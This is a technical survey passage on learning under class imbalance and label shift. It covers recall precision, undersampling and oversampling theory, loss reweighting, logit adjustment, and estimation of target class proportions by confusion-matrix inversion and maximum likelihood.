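When positives are rare, even a large test set can give an imprecise estimate of recall, the share of positives a model detects, which makes methods harder to compare. A random sample of 10,000 cases with 1% positives contains about 100 positives. If a model detects 80 of them, its measured recall is 0.8, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04 and a rough 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.88. For an 80% success rate among the 9,900 negatives, the standard error is 0.004.

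The positives account for about 99% of the sampling variance in the balanced error here, so testing the model on more negatives would hardly help. Halving the standard error of the recall requires 400 positives instead of 100, which would take 40,000 random cases in total or a targeted search for 300 more positives. The number of positives matters more than their share of the data. Ten thousand positives are plenty for measuring recall, even if they make up only 0.1% of ten million cases.

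### Why discarding majority examples can be optimal

The size of the rarest class also limits training. Undersampling keeps every minority example and an equally large random subset of the majority, so with 100 positives and 9,900 negatives it discards 98% of the data. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) proves that no method has a better worst-case rate than undersampling under label shift, given only weak assumptions about the two classes.

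In their setting, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the two classes are equally common in the target. The density of inputs within each class must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by no more than the distance between two inputs. The problem is nonparametric because the densities need not follow any formula with a fixed number of parameters. For n_min minority examples and any larger number of majority examples, the minimax excess risk satisfies

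1/(600 n_min^(1/3)) ≤ minimax excess risk ≤ C/n_min^(1/3)

where C is a constant that does not depend on either sample size. Halving the worst-case excess risk thus takes about eight times as many minority examples.

A simple method achieves the upper bound. It undersamples the data, divides the interval into K equal bins and predicts the more common label in each bin. Changes in density within a bin cause an error of order 1/K. Using more bins reduces this error but leaves fewer examples in each bin, so the relative noise grows as √(K/n_min). The two errors balance when K is proportional to n_min^(1/3), which gives a rate of n_min^(-1/3).

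The lower bound comes from a family of problems that the minority sample is too small to tell apart:

1. Divide the interval into K equal parts. Within each part, let each class's density be flat, tilted slightly to the left or tilted slightly to the right. The Lipschitz condition keeps the tilts small.
2. Choose K close to n_min^(1/3). A tilt then changes the expected number of minority examples in half of a part by less than the random variation in that number, so the sample does not reliably reveal its direction.
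3. Consider a part where the majority density is flat. The best prediction in each half depends on which way the minority density tilts. Even infinitely many majority examples contain no information about that.
4. Any method must therefore guess wrongly in a substantial share of the parts. Together these mistakes add an excess risk of order 1/K.

The theorem concerns the rate and gives little information about the error in a particular application. With 100 minority examples, the proven lower bound is only about 0.04 percentage points. Undersampling is also optimal only up to a constant factor, so discarding data can still increase the error. In a bin where the classes are equally common, undersampling makes the comparison between them about √2 times as noisy as it would be if the majority density were known exactly.

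The result also depends on the type of shift. Chatterji and colleagues also studied a problem where the training data come from a large and a small group with different inputs but the same P(Y|X). An example from the large group then helps with the small one wherever their inputs overlap. The corresponding lower bound shrinks as the cube root of n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ grows, where n_min and n_maj are the sizes of the small and large groups and τ runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical inputs. With groups of 9,900 and 100 examples, this sum is 200 when there is no overlap and 5,100 when τ = 0.5. Under label shift, overlap between classes does not help in this way, because examples from one class give no information about the density of inputs in the other.

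To see whether neural networks behave similarly, Chatterji and colleagues trained image classifiers on 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, setting aside a fifth for validation. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of each animal. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about six percentage points, while adding only cats brought little or no gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. Adding both animals in the original 5:1 ratio raised accuracy slightly more than adding only dogs, by less than two further points. Because this gain came without making the classes more equal, it supports the view that the main constraint was the number of minority examples, at least for this pair of classes.

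Undersampling is a strong baseline and optimal in the worst case, but other methods may do better on data with more structure than the Lipschitz densities the theorem assumes. For example, if both classes are known to follow normal distributions with the same unknown spread, the majority examples can be used to estimate the spread precisely, and the minority examples are needed only to estimate their own class's mean. Real images also appear to have useful structure. In published results that Chatterji and colleagues collected for two image benchmarks with a 10:1 imbalance, the best method was 87.8% accurate on one and 59.5% on the other, compared with 84.6% and 53.1% for undersampling.

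### Duplicated and synthetic examples

Oversampling keeps all the data and adds minority examples until the classes are balanced. The additions may be copies of existing examples or new ones drawn from an estimate of the minority distribution. Xia and Klusowski analysed both by treating imbalance as transfer learning, meaning the use of data from one distribution to perform well on another. With 9,900 negatives and 100 positives, the analyst adds J = 9,800 artificial positives and trains on all 19,800 examples. If the model class contains the true target probabilities and the loss is at most b, then with high probability

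excess risk ≤ 12R + 4bV + 28b|s − 1/2| + sampling error

- R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the model class can match random noise in N + J examples from the true target, where N is the original sample size.
- V is the total variation distance between the synthetic and true minority distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.
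- s is the expected share of majority examples in the enlarged sample. It is 1/2 when J = 9,800, so this term disappears.

The sampling error shrinks as 1/√(N + J). Together with R, it gives the error that would remain if all 19,800 examples were genuine and balanced. Xia and Klusowski call the term containing V the "cost of transfer". It is the extra error from using an estimated minority distribution. The analyst has only 100 positives from which to estimate that distribution, so the rare class still limits accuracy.

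One way to estimate it is kernel density estimation, which spreads each observed example over nearby inputs. For a density with smoothness β and d input variables, the expected distance V shrinks at the rate N₁^(−β/(2β+d)), where N₁ is the number of minority examples. With one input and β = 1, this is N₁^(−1/3), the same rate as in the undersampling theorem. With ten inputs it is N₁^(−1/12), so halving this part of the bound takes 4,096 times as many minority examples.

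The general bound is uninformative for random oversampling, which copies minority examples chosen at random. The copies all lie on the same 100 points, and a distribution concentrated on those points is at the maximum distance, 1, from any continuous distribution. Xia and Klusowski therefore proved a separate guarantee for random oversampling. Up to logarithmic factors, the guarantee matches training on 2N₁ genuine examples from the balanced target, which in the example is 200, the size of the undersampled dataset. They recommend undersampling when computing power is scarce and random oversampling when data are scarce, although they proved similar guarantees for both and the bounds do not show either to be better.

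The best-known method for creating new examples is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique. It picks a minority example, chooses one of its k nearest minority neighbours and places a new example at a random point on the line between them. If the loss changes smoothly with the input, the bound for SMOTE has all the terms of the bound for random oversampling, plus others that include (k/N₁)^(1/d), where N₁ is the number of minority examples and d is the number of input features. With k = 5 and ten features, this quantity is 0.74 for 100 minority examples and still 0.47 for 10,000. Ahmad and colleagues found the same dependence under a different assumption, that the minority class has enough probability near each of its inputs. Their result supports using a small k, such as the customary five.

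Simulations also suggest that SMOTE performs worse than random oversampling, which its larger upper bound alone does not prove. Xia and Klusowski drew two classes from normal distributions, with 90% of cases in one class, and fitted logistic regressions. They kept the distance between the class means constant as they added inputs. SMOTE had a higher excess risk than random oversampling in virtually all the simulations, and its relative disadvantage grew with the number of inputs. However, these data suit logistic regression, which does not need smoothing to generalise between examples. A method that relies on nearby examples might benefit more from SMOTE.

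Ahmad and colleagues provide some evidence for that in a study of kernel oversampling, which copies a minority example and adds random noise of typical size h. For a classifier that compares estimated class densities, their bound contains a noise term of order (N₁h^d)^(−1/2) and a bias of order h² when the densities are smooth enough. Balancing the two gives h proportional to N₁^(−1/(d+4)), which is Scott's rule, a standard choice in density estimation. In their experiments, this choice sometimes helped kernel and nearest-neighbour classifiers considerably but made less difference to logistic regression.

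Synthetic examples can also help when the generator contains information that the labelled sample lacks. For example, the analyst may know the shape of the minority distribution, or a generative model may have been trained on similar cases from other data. A generator fitted only to the 100 positives adds no such information, because it computes every artificial example from those positives and random numbers. It can still help a particular learning method by smoothing the data, but it cannot bring the error below a lower bound that applies to all methods.

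*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves such a limit for a measure of how unequally a classifier treats two groups. When the proportions of each group and label are fixed, no procedure can have a worst-case rate better than n^(−1/2), however much independent randomness it uses. The paper's augmentation method matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor and the generator's error. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data* (2026), where each input is a whole curve, likewise splits its bound into a rate for the raw data, an error due to imbalance and a generation error. Changing how many synthetic examples go to each class only moves the error due to imbalance from one term to another.

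### Why reweighting the loss can stop working

An analyst can also leave the data alone and multiply the loss on each positive by 99. In expectation this is the same as copying positives, and it gives the right target loss under label shift. Weighting changes a simple model that cannot fit every training example, because the weights determine which mistakes the model makes. A large neural network may make no mistakes on the training set, in which case it doesn't have to trade one mistake for another.

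The reason is easiest to see in a linear model that separates the two classes perfectly. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the model multiplies all its scores by a larger number c. Let m₁ be the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest positive and m₀ the distance to the nearest negative. Once c is large, the losses on these two examples are roughly 99e^(−cm₁) and e^(−cm₀). If the total gap m₁ + m₀ is fixed, the combined loss is lowest when

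m₁ − m₀ = (ln 99)/c

At c = 10, the weight leaves the boundary 0.46 further from the positive example than from the negative one, but at c = 1,000 the difference is 0.0046. As training continues and c grows, the boundary moves towards the midpoint between the nearest examples of the two classes, whatever the weight.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that ordinary networks behave in much the same way. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data this effect had largely disappeared. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs,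 which removes some random variation, but it still shows that the weights mattered little. The effect also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

Anything that stops the scores from growing should preserve some of the weights' influence. L2 regularisation does this by penalising large parameters, and Byrd and Lipton found that it partly restored that influence. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not penalise large parameters and did not restore it. With L2 regularisation, the strength of the correction for imbalance depends on an otherwise unrelated setting, the size of the penalty. The remedy is also unreliable. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found that L2 regularisation restored none of the influence when the classes were imbalanced.

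Stopping training early is another option, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the training dynamics behind it. A third option is to retrain only the network's last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses the case where that layer has too few parameters to fit every example, so loss weights still affect the result. Undersampling can work even when the model separates the classes, because removing majority examples changes which ones lie nearest to the boundary.

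### Logit adjustment and class-dependent margins

Logit adjustment builds the probability correction into training. A logit is the score a network gives a class before converting the scores to probabilities. During training, the method adds ln p(y) to the score h(x, y) of each class, where p(y) is the class's share of the training data. The fitted probability of a class is then proportional to p(y)e^(h(x,y)), so if the fit is perfect, e^(h(x,y)) is proportional to P(y|x)/p(y). Choosing the class with the highest unadjusted score h therefore minimises the balanced error.

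Some users multiply the added term by a tuned constant τ. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) proved in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* that the method is consistent for balanced error only at τ = 1. A method is consistent in this sense if minimising its training loss over all possible models, with unlimited data, also minimises the balanced error. With 1% positives, τ = 1 gives the correct threshold of 0.01 on the source probability, while τ = 0.5 gives about 0.09.

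Logit adjustment adds a constant to the scores, but this does not solve the problem of separable data. Let s be the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. The adjustment changes the loss on a positive from ln(1 + e^(−s)) to ln(1 + 99e^(−s)), which is about 99e^(−s) when s is large. The loss on a negative becomes about e^(−s)/99. The adjustment then acts like a very large weight, and its effect fades in the same way as the scores grow.

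Multiplying the scores has an effect that persists however large they become. If the loss divides s by ρ₁ for positives and by ρ₀ for negatives, the boundary in the linear example approaches the position where m₁/ρ₁ = m₀/ρ₀. *Thumb on the Scale* notes that a loss of this type, the vector-scaling loss, had already overcome the failure of weighting in models with more parameters than examples.

*Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows which class should get the wider margin, or distance from the boundary, when the goal is to minimise plain error. If the classes are separable and their inputs have similar magnitudes, the paper's error bound is lowest for a fixed total margin when n₁/ρ₁² + n₀/ρ₀² is as small as possible, where n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are their margins. Each margin should then be proportional to the cube root of its class size, so the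 larger class gets the wider margin. With 9,900 negatives and 100 positives, the negatives get 82% of the total margin. An earlier method, LDAM, makes each margin inversely proportional to the fourth root of its class size, which gives the positives 76%.

The two recommendations differ because LDAM's analysis concerns balanced error. Under plain error, most future cases are negatives, so it helps to keep the boundary away from them. Balanced error counts both classes equally, and the boundary of the class with fewer examples is less certain. Results on weighting differ for the same reason. *Balancing the Scales* proves that cost-weighted losses are inconsistent for plain error, while Cortes, Mohri and Zhong prove that class weighting is consistent for balanced error.

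Both papers report tests of their methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the results when the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest and the class sizes in between fell exponentially. The two columns come from separate experiments with slightly different networks.

| Training method | Plain error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 4.4% | 27.2% |
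| Cross-entropy weighted by class | 6.7% | 28.0% |
| Logit adjustment | 4.3% | 22.3% |
| LDAM | 4.2% | 26.6% |
| IMMAX, the margin method of *Balancing the Scales* | 3.4% | not tested |
| Class weights with class-dependent margins (GCA) | not tested | 21.9% |
| Generalised logit adjustment (GLA) | not tested | 20.7% |

Class weighting increased the plain error, as expected of a method with a different target. It also did not reduce the balanced error, which is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's findings, although the experiment does not isolate the cause. Logit adjustment and the two newer losses reduced the balanced error by about five to seven percentage points.

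Cortes, Mohri and Zhong introduced those two losses, GCA and GLA, and bounded how far a model's balanced error can be from the lowest attainable. If the training loss is within t of its minimum and the model class is flexible enough, the bound is √(2t)/p_min for standard logit adjustment and √(2t/p_min) for the basic GCA loss, where p_min is the share of the rarest class. At p_min = 0.01, the second bound is a tenth of the first for the same t. But the GCA loss multiplies errors on the rarest class by 1/p_min, so the same t does not mean the two models fit equally well. The GCA guarantee also covers models with bounded scores, for which logit adjustment can fail.

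These guarantees do not explain why GCA did well in the experiments. The consistency theorem sets all the margins ρ to 1, which turns the basic GCA loss into ordinary class-weighted cross-entropy, one of the least accurate methods in the table. The experiments instead searched for margins near the cube root of the class size. Such margins favour the common classes, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that reducing balanced error requires wider margins around rare ones. The results support the tuned combination of weights and margins, but the theory behind that combination is less settled.

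The balanced errors are also less precise than they look, because both papers thinned the test set in the same proportions as the training set. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the rarest class kept about ten. The standard error of a recall measured on ten images can be as high as 0.16. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong also tested an imbalance of 1,000 to 1, which leaves about one test image in the rarest class.

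## Label shift: estimating new class proportions without labels

The corrections for class imbalance require the target's class proportions. A hospital facing a surge in some disease does not know its new proportions, but if the change is a pure label shift, it can estimate them from unlabelled scans. The estimate is more precise when the classes look more different.

### The target inputs as a mixture

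Let P_k be the distribution of inputs within class k, and π_k the share of class k in the target. Under label shift, drawing a target input means drawing a class and then an input from the same P_k as in the source, so

P_T(X) = π₁P₁(X) + … + π_K P_K(X)

Labelled source data determine every P_k, and unlabelled target data determine P_T(X). Only the target class proportions are unknown, and since they sum to one, there are K − 1 numbers to estimate. This assumes that every target class occurs in the source data, and classes that don't need other methods.

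The proportions are identifiable if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others (the weights may be negative). To prove this, suppose that two sets of proportions, π and π′, give the same target inputs. Subtracting one mixture from the other gives

(π₁ − π′₁)P₁ + … + (π_K − π′_K)P_K = 0

Under linear independence, such a sum is zero only if every coefficient is zero, so π = π′.

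The converse holds if every class has a positive share of the target. If the distributions are linearly dependent, there are numbers v_k, not all zero, for which the sum of v_k P_k is zero. Each P_k has total probability one, so the v_k add up to zero. Adding a small multiple of v to π therefore gives another valid set of proportions with the same input distribution. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this result in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* and add that, for continuous inputs, the independence must not depend on a set of inputs with probability zero.

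With two classes, a violation means that both have the same input distribution. With three, a violation can occur even if all three distributions differ. Suppose shadows appear in 20% of healthy patients, 90% of patients with one disease and 55% of patients with another. If 55% of the target scans show a shadow, every patient may have the second disease, or half may be healthy and half may have the first disease. A yes-or-no input generally cannot identify the proportions of three classes, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. Exceptions occur only when some classes are missing from the target. For example, if 90% of the scans show a shadow, all the patients must have the first disease.

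### Inverting the confusion matrix

Estimating the full distribution of an image within each class is impractical. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, replace the image with the prediction of an existing classifier. The prediction depends only on the input, so under label shift the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate within a class as before. Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation, has three steps:

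1. On labelled source cases kept out of training, measure how often the classifier predicts class i and the true class is j. These frequencies form the confusion matrix C.
2. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target cases and record the share q_i that it assigns to each class.
3. Solve Cw = q for the weights w_j = P_T(Y=j)/P_S(Y=j), then multiply each weight by the class's source share to get its target share.

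The equation in the third step is the mixture equation for predictions. Multiplying an entry of C by w_j turns the source frequency of "predicted i, truly j" into its target frequency, and summing over j gives q_i. The solution is unique if C is invertible, even if the classifier is inaccurate or biased. Epidemiologists had used a forerunner of this correction since the 1960s, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper.

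With two classes, the method reduces to one formula. Let t be the true positive rate (the share of ill patients whom the classifier calls ill), f the false positive rate and q the share of target patients called ill. Then

π = (q − f)/(t − f)

In the hospital example, t = 0.9, f = 0.2 and q = 0.76, which gives π = 0.8. Counting the positive predictions would give 0.76.

Predictions can contain less information than the inputs. The rule that calls everybody healthy has true and false positive rates of zero, so its confusion matrix has no inverse, even though the proportions can be identified from the scans. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities in this case. A model that predicts a one-third probability of illness for patients with a shadow and 1.4% for the others has a higher average output for ill patients than for healthy ones, so π can be recovered.

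### When the classes are hard to tell apart

The formula divides any error in q, the share of positive predictions, by t − f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, an error of 0.01 in q becomes an error of 0.014 in the estimated proportion. With t = 0.55 and f = 0.45, it becomes 0.1. In the table, 80% of target patients are ill and the analyst knows both rates exactly.

| Data from the target | Result of an error of 0.01 in the observed share | Standard error with 1,000 patients | Patients needed for a standard error of 0.02 |
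|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.010 | 0.013 | 400 |
| Predictions with rates 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.019 | about 930 |
| Predictions with rates 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.100 | 0.158 | about 62,000 |

Both classifiers identify the proportion, since infinitely many scans would determine it exactly. But the variance grows without limit as the two rates approach each other, so the estimate becomes useless well before the proportion stops being identifiable. Checking that the estimated confusion matrix is invertible does not detect this problem, because sampling noise usually makes it invertible even if the true matrix is not.

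Errors in the rates also cause errors in the estimate, and more target data cannot remove them. An error of δ in the true positive rate moves the estimate by about πδ/(t − f). If the hospital measured a true positive rate of 0.9 on 100 ill patients, the standard error of that rate is 0.03. This adds an error of about 0.034 to the estimated proportion, which is more than the 0.019 from sampling 1,000 target patients.

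Lipton and colleagues proved a general bound for n source cases, m target cases and K classes. With high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + K log m / m)

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero when the matrix has no inverse. The theorem applies only if n exceeds 80 log n/σ². If half the source patients are ill, that means about 5,800 source cases for the better classifier and 414,000 for the worse one.

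An analyst can report this uncertainty as an interval. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) starts with a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted share. It then uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest weight for each class among all sets of non-negative weights compatible with some values inside those intervals. The resulting intervals are valid at any sample size and never wider than those from an earlier method, which carries the confidence intervals through the steps of solving the equations.

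The same reasoning applies to the two-class formula. If each rate and the predicted share may be off by 0.02, the proportion lies between 0.74 and 0.86 for the better classifier and between 0.4 and 1 for the worse one. Ignoring this uncertainty also affects later steps. Li and colleagues used estimated weights to build sets of labels meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target cases, coverage was often well below 90%, even though the weight estimates were unbiased.

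### Shrinking uncertain weights

An estimated confusion matrix may be closer to singular than the true one, and inverting it can then give wildly wrong weights. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, pull the weights towards 1, the value that means no shift. They write w = 1 + θ and choose θ to minimise

‖Ĉθ − (q̂ − Ĉ1)‖ + Δ‖θ‖

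Here Ĉ is the estimated confusion matrix, q̂ is the predicted shares, the second 1 is a vector of ones, and Δ is an upper bound on the likely error in Ĉ. The first term measures how poorly the weights fit the target predictions, and the second term penalises a large shift. The final weights are 1 + λθ̂, where λ ranges from 0, which ignores the estimate, to 1, which uses it in full.

The penalty can remove the correction entirely. Suppose Ĉ and q̂ are exactly right for the classifier with rates of 0.55 and 0.45, and half the source patients are ill. The smallest singular value is then 0.05. The minimisation recovers the whole shift if Δ is below 0.05, but returns θ̂ = 0 if Δ is above 0.05, however many target scans there are. Regularisation prevents a noisy estimate from doing more harm than the uncorrected shift, but it adds no information about the proportions.

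The error bound for θ̂ also has σ in the denominator, but it needs no minimum sample size and depends less on the number of classes. For a model trained with the final weights, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that

excess risk ≤ training error term + (1 − λ)‖θ‖ + λ × (error bound for θ̂)

The second term accounts for the error from ignoring part of the shift, and the third for the error from noisy weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they recommend λ = 1 if m is at least 1/(θ_max²(σ − 1/√n)²) and λ = 0 otherwise, where θ_max is the largest shift the analyst wants to guard against.

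Suppose half of 10,000 source patients are ill, and the analyst wants to guard against that share rising to 80%. The rule requires about 12 target scans with the better classifier and 870 with the worse one. To guard against a rise to only 53.5%, even the better classifier needs about 900 scans, because leaving such a small shift uncorrected does little damage. These figures are for comparison and are not recommended sample sizes, because the rule omits constants.

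In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, the regularised weights had about a tenth of the estimation error of earlier methods when the shift and target sample were both large. With few target cases, applying the weights partially gave accuracy at least 10% higher than applying them fully or not at all. The bound does not explain this result, because it is linear in λ and so is always lowest at 0 or 1.

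### Maximum likelihood

A third approach uses the model's predicted probabilities and looks for the proportions that make the target inputs most likely. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed it in 2002, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, improved it for neural networks. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm finds the answer by alternating two simple steps:

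1. Start with the source proportions as the current estimate.
2. Correct every target patient's predicted probabilities as if the current estimate were right, using the usual correction for known proportions.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target patients. This average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

In the hospital example, the source probability of illness is 9/11 with a shadow and 1/9 without one. In the first round, step 2 leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the algorithm averages them and gives 0.648, the answer under covariate shift. The next rounds give 0.723, 0.760 and 0.778, and the estimates converge to 0.8. Tasche has extended the algorithm to numerical labels.

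EM maximises the average of log(Σ_k w_k p_k(x)) over the target inputs, where p_k(x) is the predicted source probability of class k. The expression inside the logarithm is linear in the weights w_k, so the function is concave, as Alexandari and colleagues showed. EM therefore cannot stop at a local maximum below the global maximum. Several sets of proportions can still fit equally well, but linear independence again rules this out.

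### What miscalibrated and coarse predictions cost

Maximum likelihood relies on calibrated probabilities, meaning that among source patients given the same set of class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. Calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough. Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true weights if the model is calibrated in this sense and its confusion matrix, computed from the probabilities, is invertible.

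An example adapted from their paper shows the effect of overconfidence. A test has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and half the source patients are ill. The calibrated probability of illness is then 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. In a target where 80% are ill, 68% of results are positive, and maximum likelihood recovers 0.8. If the model's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 instead, using them in maximum likelihood in effect assumes that the test errs only 5% of the time. The estimate is then (0.68 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.7, and more target data will not correct it. Confusion-matrix inversion still gives 0.8 because it uses the measured error rates.

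If the true error rate is ε in both classes and the model's probabilities imply a rate of c, the bias in the estimated proportion is (ε − c)(1 − 2π)/(1 − 2c). The bias grows with the miscalibration and with the distance of π from its source value of one half. It is zero when there is no shift, so testing the procedure on fresh source data would not reveal it in this example.

Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often left the average predicted probability of a class different from its true share. They added an adjustable constant for each class and fitted these constants and the temperature on held-out source data. They also set the source proportions in EM to the average predicted probabilities, which ensures that EM estimates no shift when there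 is none. With this calibration, maximum likelihood generally estimated shifts better than both confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images.

Garg and colleagues explained why maximum likelihood does better. Both methods match the distribution of a summary of the input between the mixture and the target. Confusion-matrix inversion uses the predicted class as this summary, while maximum likelihood uses all the predicted probabilities. Confusion-matrix inversion also calibrates predictions, because it replaces each one with the class frequencies among source cases that received the same prediction. But it treats a patient with a 51% chance of illness the same as one with a 99% chance.

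In their experiments, maximum likelihood with calibrated probabilities had two to ten times lower mean squared error than confusion-matrix inversion, depending on the size of the shift. This advantage disappeared when they gave maximum likelihood only the predicted classes, so the gain came from the information in the probabilities rather than the fitting method.

The loss from coarse predictions can be calculated for one of their test problems, assuming unlimited source data and a large target sample. The two classes follow normal distributions with means two standard deviations apart and are equally common in the source. If they are also equally common in the target, using only the predicted class raises the variance of the estimated proportion by about 18%. If one class makes up 1% of the target, using only the predicted class makes the variance about 4.7 times as large. The most informative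 inputs for estimating a rare class's proportion almost never occur in the common class, and the predicted class does not distinguish them from borderline cases.

The error bound of Garg and colleagues contains both costs:

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/σ_f) × (sampling error of order 1/√m + constant × calibration error)

The quantity σ_f measures how much the predictions vary between classes, and making the predictions coarser reduces it. Only the sampling error falls as the target sample grows. Fitting the calibration on more source data reduces the calibration error, but only to the minimum that the chosen type of calibration can reach.

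In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) still treat calibrated maximum likelihood as the main method to improve on. Their alternative starts with the class counts among the most confident predictions, then adds the remaining cases in order of confidence, updating the proportions after each one. They report better results than EM on handwritten digits and small photographs. But the method counts each case as its most probable class, which can be wrong even when the probabilities are exactly right. In the hospital example, it would count every shadow as an illness and return 0.76. It therefore depends on an accurate classifier, which is achievable on those two datasets.

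### How fast the excess risk can fall

Estimated proportions are usually a means to better predictions. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, derived the minimax rate for the excess risk with two classes and d input variables. They assume that neither class is very rare in either distribution. The density of inputs within each class has smoothness α, at most 1, and a margin parameter β is larger when fewer cases lie near the decision boundary. With n labelled source cases and m target cases, the rates are

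- unlabelled target: [max(n^(−2α/(2α+d)), 1/m)]^((1+β)/2)
- labelled target: [max((n + m)^(−2α/(2α+d)), 1/m)]^((1+β)/2)

The first term in each maximum comes from estimating the class-conditional densities, and 1/m comes from estimating the target proportions. For a one-dimensional input with α = 1 and β = 0, the density term gives n^(−1/3), the same exponent as in the undersampling theorem.

Target labels improve the density estimates only by increasing the number of labelled cases from n to n + m. Suppose d = 4, α = 1, β = 0 and there are a million source cases. The unlabelled rate is then the larger of n^(−1/6) and m^(−1/2), which are equal at m = 100. Ignoring constants, once m exceeds roughly 100, error in the density estimates limits accuracy, and labelling 100 target cases would only increase the sample for those estimates from 1,000,000 to 1,000,100. Maity and colleagues conclude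 that source labels are as informative as target labels once the target sample is large enough. This advantage is specific to label shift and disappears if P(X|Y) has changed.

Confusion-matrix inversion achieves the unlabelled rate, although maximum likelihood is more precise. Using coarse predictions increases the error by a constant factor, which does not affect the rate. The rate also does not show how well separated the classes are, because the proof requires a classifier whose confusion matrix is bounded away from singular. If both classes had the same input distribution, unlabelled data could not show whether 10% or 90% of patients were ill, though target labels would show this quickly. Choosing the wrong majority class would add 80 percentage points of excess risk.

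### When label shift holds only approximately

A new scanner could make shadows easier to see in everyone. Suppose 80% of target patients are ill, but the true positive rate has risen from 0.9 to 0.95 and the false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.25. The share of positive predictions is then 0.81, and an analyst who uses the old rates estimates that 87% are ill. With the weaker classifier, the same rise of 0.05 in both rates would add 0.5 to the estimate, before any limit at 1. Poor separation magnifies the error from violating the assumption as well as the error from noise, but a larger sample reduces only the error from noise.

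Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, provides a guarantee that allows for such violations. The estimator compares candidate mixtures with a modified likelihood-ratio test in which no single observation can contribute more than 1 in either direction. Lecestre proved that the maximum likelihood estimate, whenever it exists, is one of these estimators, so the guarantee covers the EM algorithm too. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

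C‖π̂ − π‖₁² ≤ violation + (K log(m/K) + ξ)/m

The last term is sampling error, which gives a rate of 1/√m up to a logarithm. The violation term depends on what has gone wrong:

- If a share λ of the target inputs comes from some unrelated distribution, the term is λ, whatever that distribution is.
- If a share of the individual target cases are outliers, the term is that share.
- If the class-conditional distributions have changed, or the analyst estimated them poorly, the term is the largest squared Hellinger distance between an assumed distribution and the true one. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

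The constant C shrinks as the classes become harder to separate. It depends on the smallest total variation distance between any mixture of some classes and any mixture of the rest. With two classes, this is the distance between them. For a binary input, that distance is 0.7 if the input's rates in the two classes are 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.1 if they are 0.55 and 0.45.

A small violation therefore causes a limited error, but the error may be much larger than the violation. The bound is on the squared error, so 1% contamination allows an error of order 0.1, although in the hospital example 1% of stray scans could move the estimate by at most 0.011. The bound is also far too loose to use numerically, because with the constants in the proof it doesn't limit the error for the better classifier until there are more than 600 million target scans. It does show that the maximum likelihood estimate degrades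 gradually, which supports earlier experiments in which EM was more robust than confusion-matrix inversion.

Larger violations of the label-shift assumption can remove most of the benefit of estimating class proportions. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) compares estimators by how much they improve a method that passes labels from source to target cases. On single-cell data, where the measurement process had also changed, knowing the true proportions raised recall by 0.324. Confusion-matrix inversion, its regularised form and maximum likelihood achieved only 5% to 18% of that gain. On photographs of everyday objects in different styles, they achieved 29% to 43%.

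Other estimators did better, but the best one differed between the datasets. Labelling the single cells by their nearest neighbours achieved 69% of the possible gain, and a method based on optimal transport achieved 59% on the photographs. Even a rough estimate was useful, since moving 30% of the way from the source proportions to the true ones gave half the gain.

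## Unseen classes and numerical outcomes

Under label shift, the class proportions in the target are unique when every target class occurs in the training data and the classes' input distributions are linearly independent. They are no longer unique if the target contains a class that was absent from training, such as a new disease. When the outcome is a number, such as a severity score, a unique solution often still exists, but small errors in the data can change it greatly.

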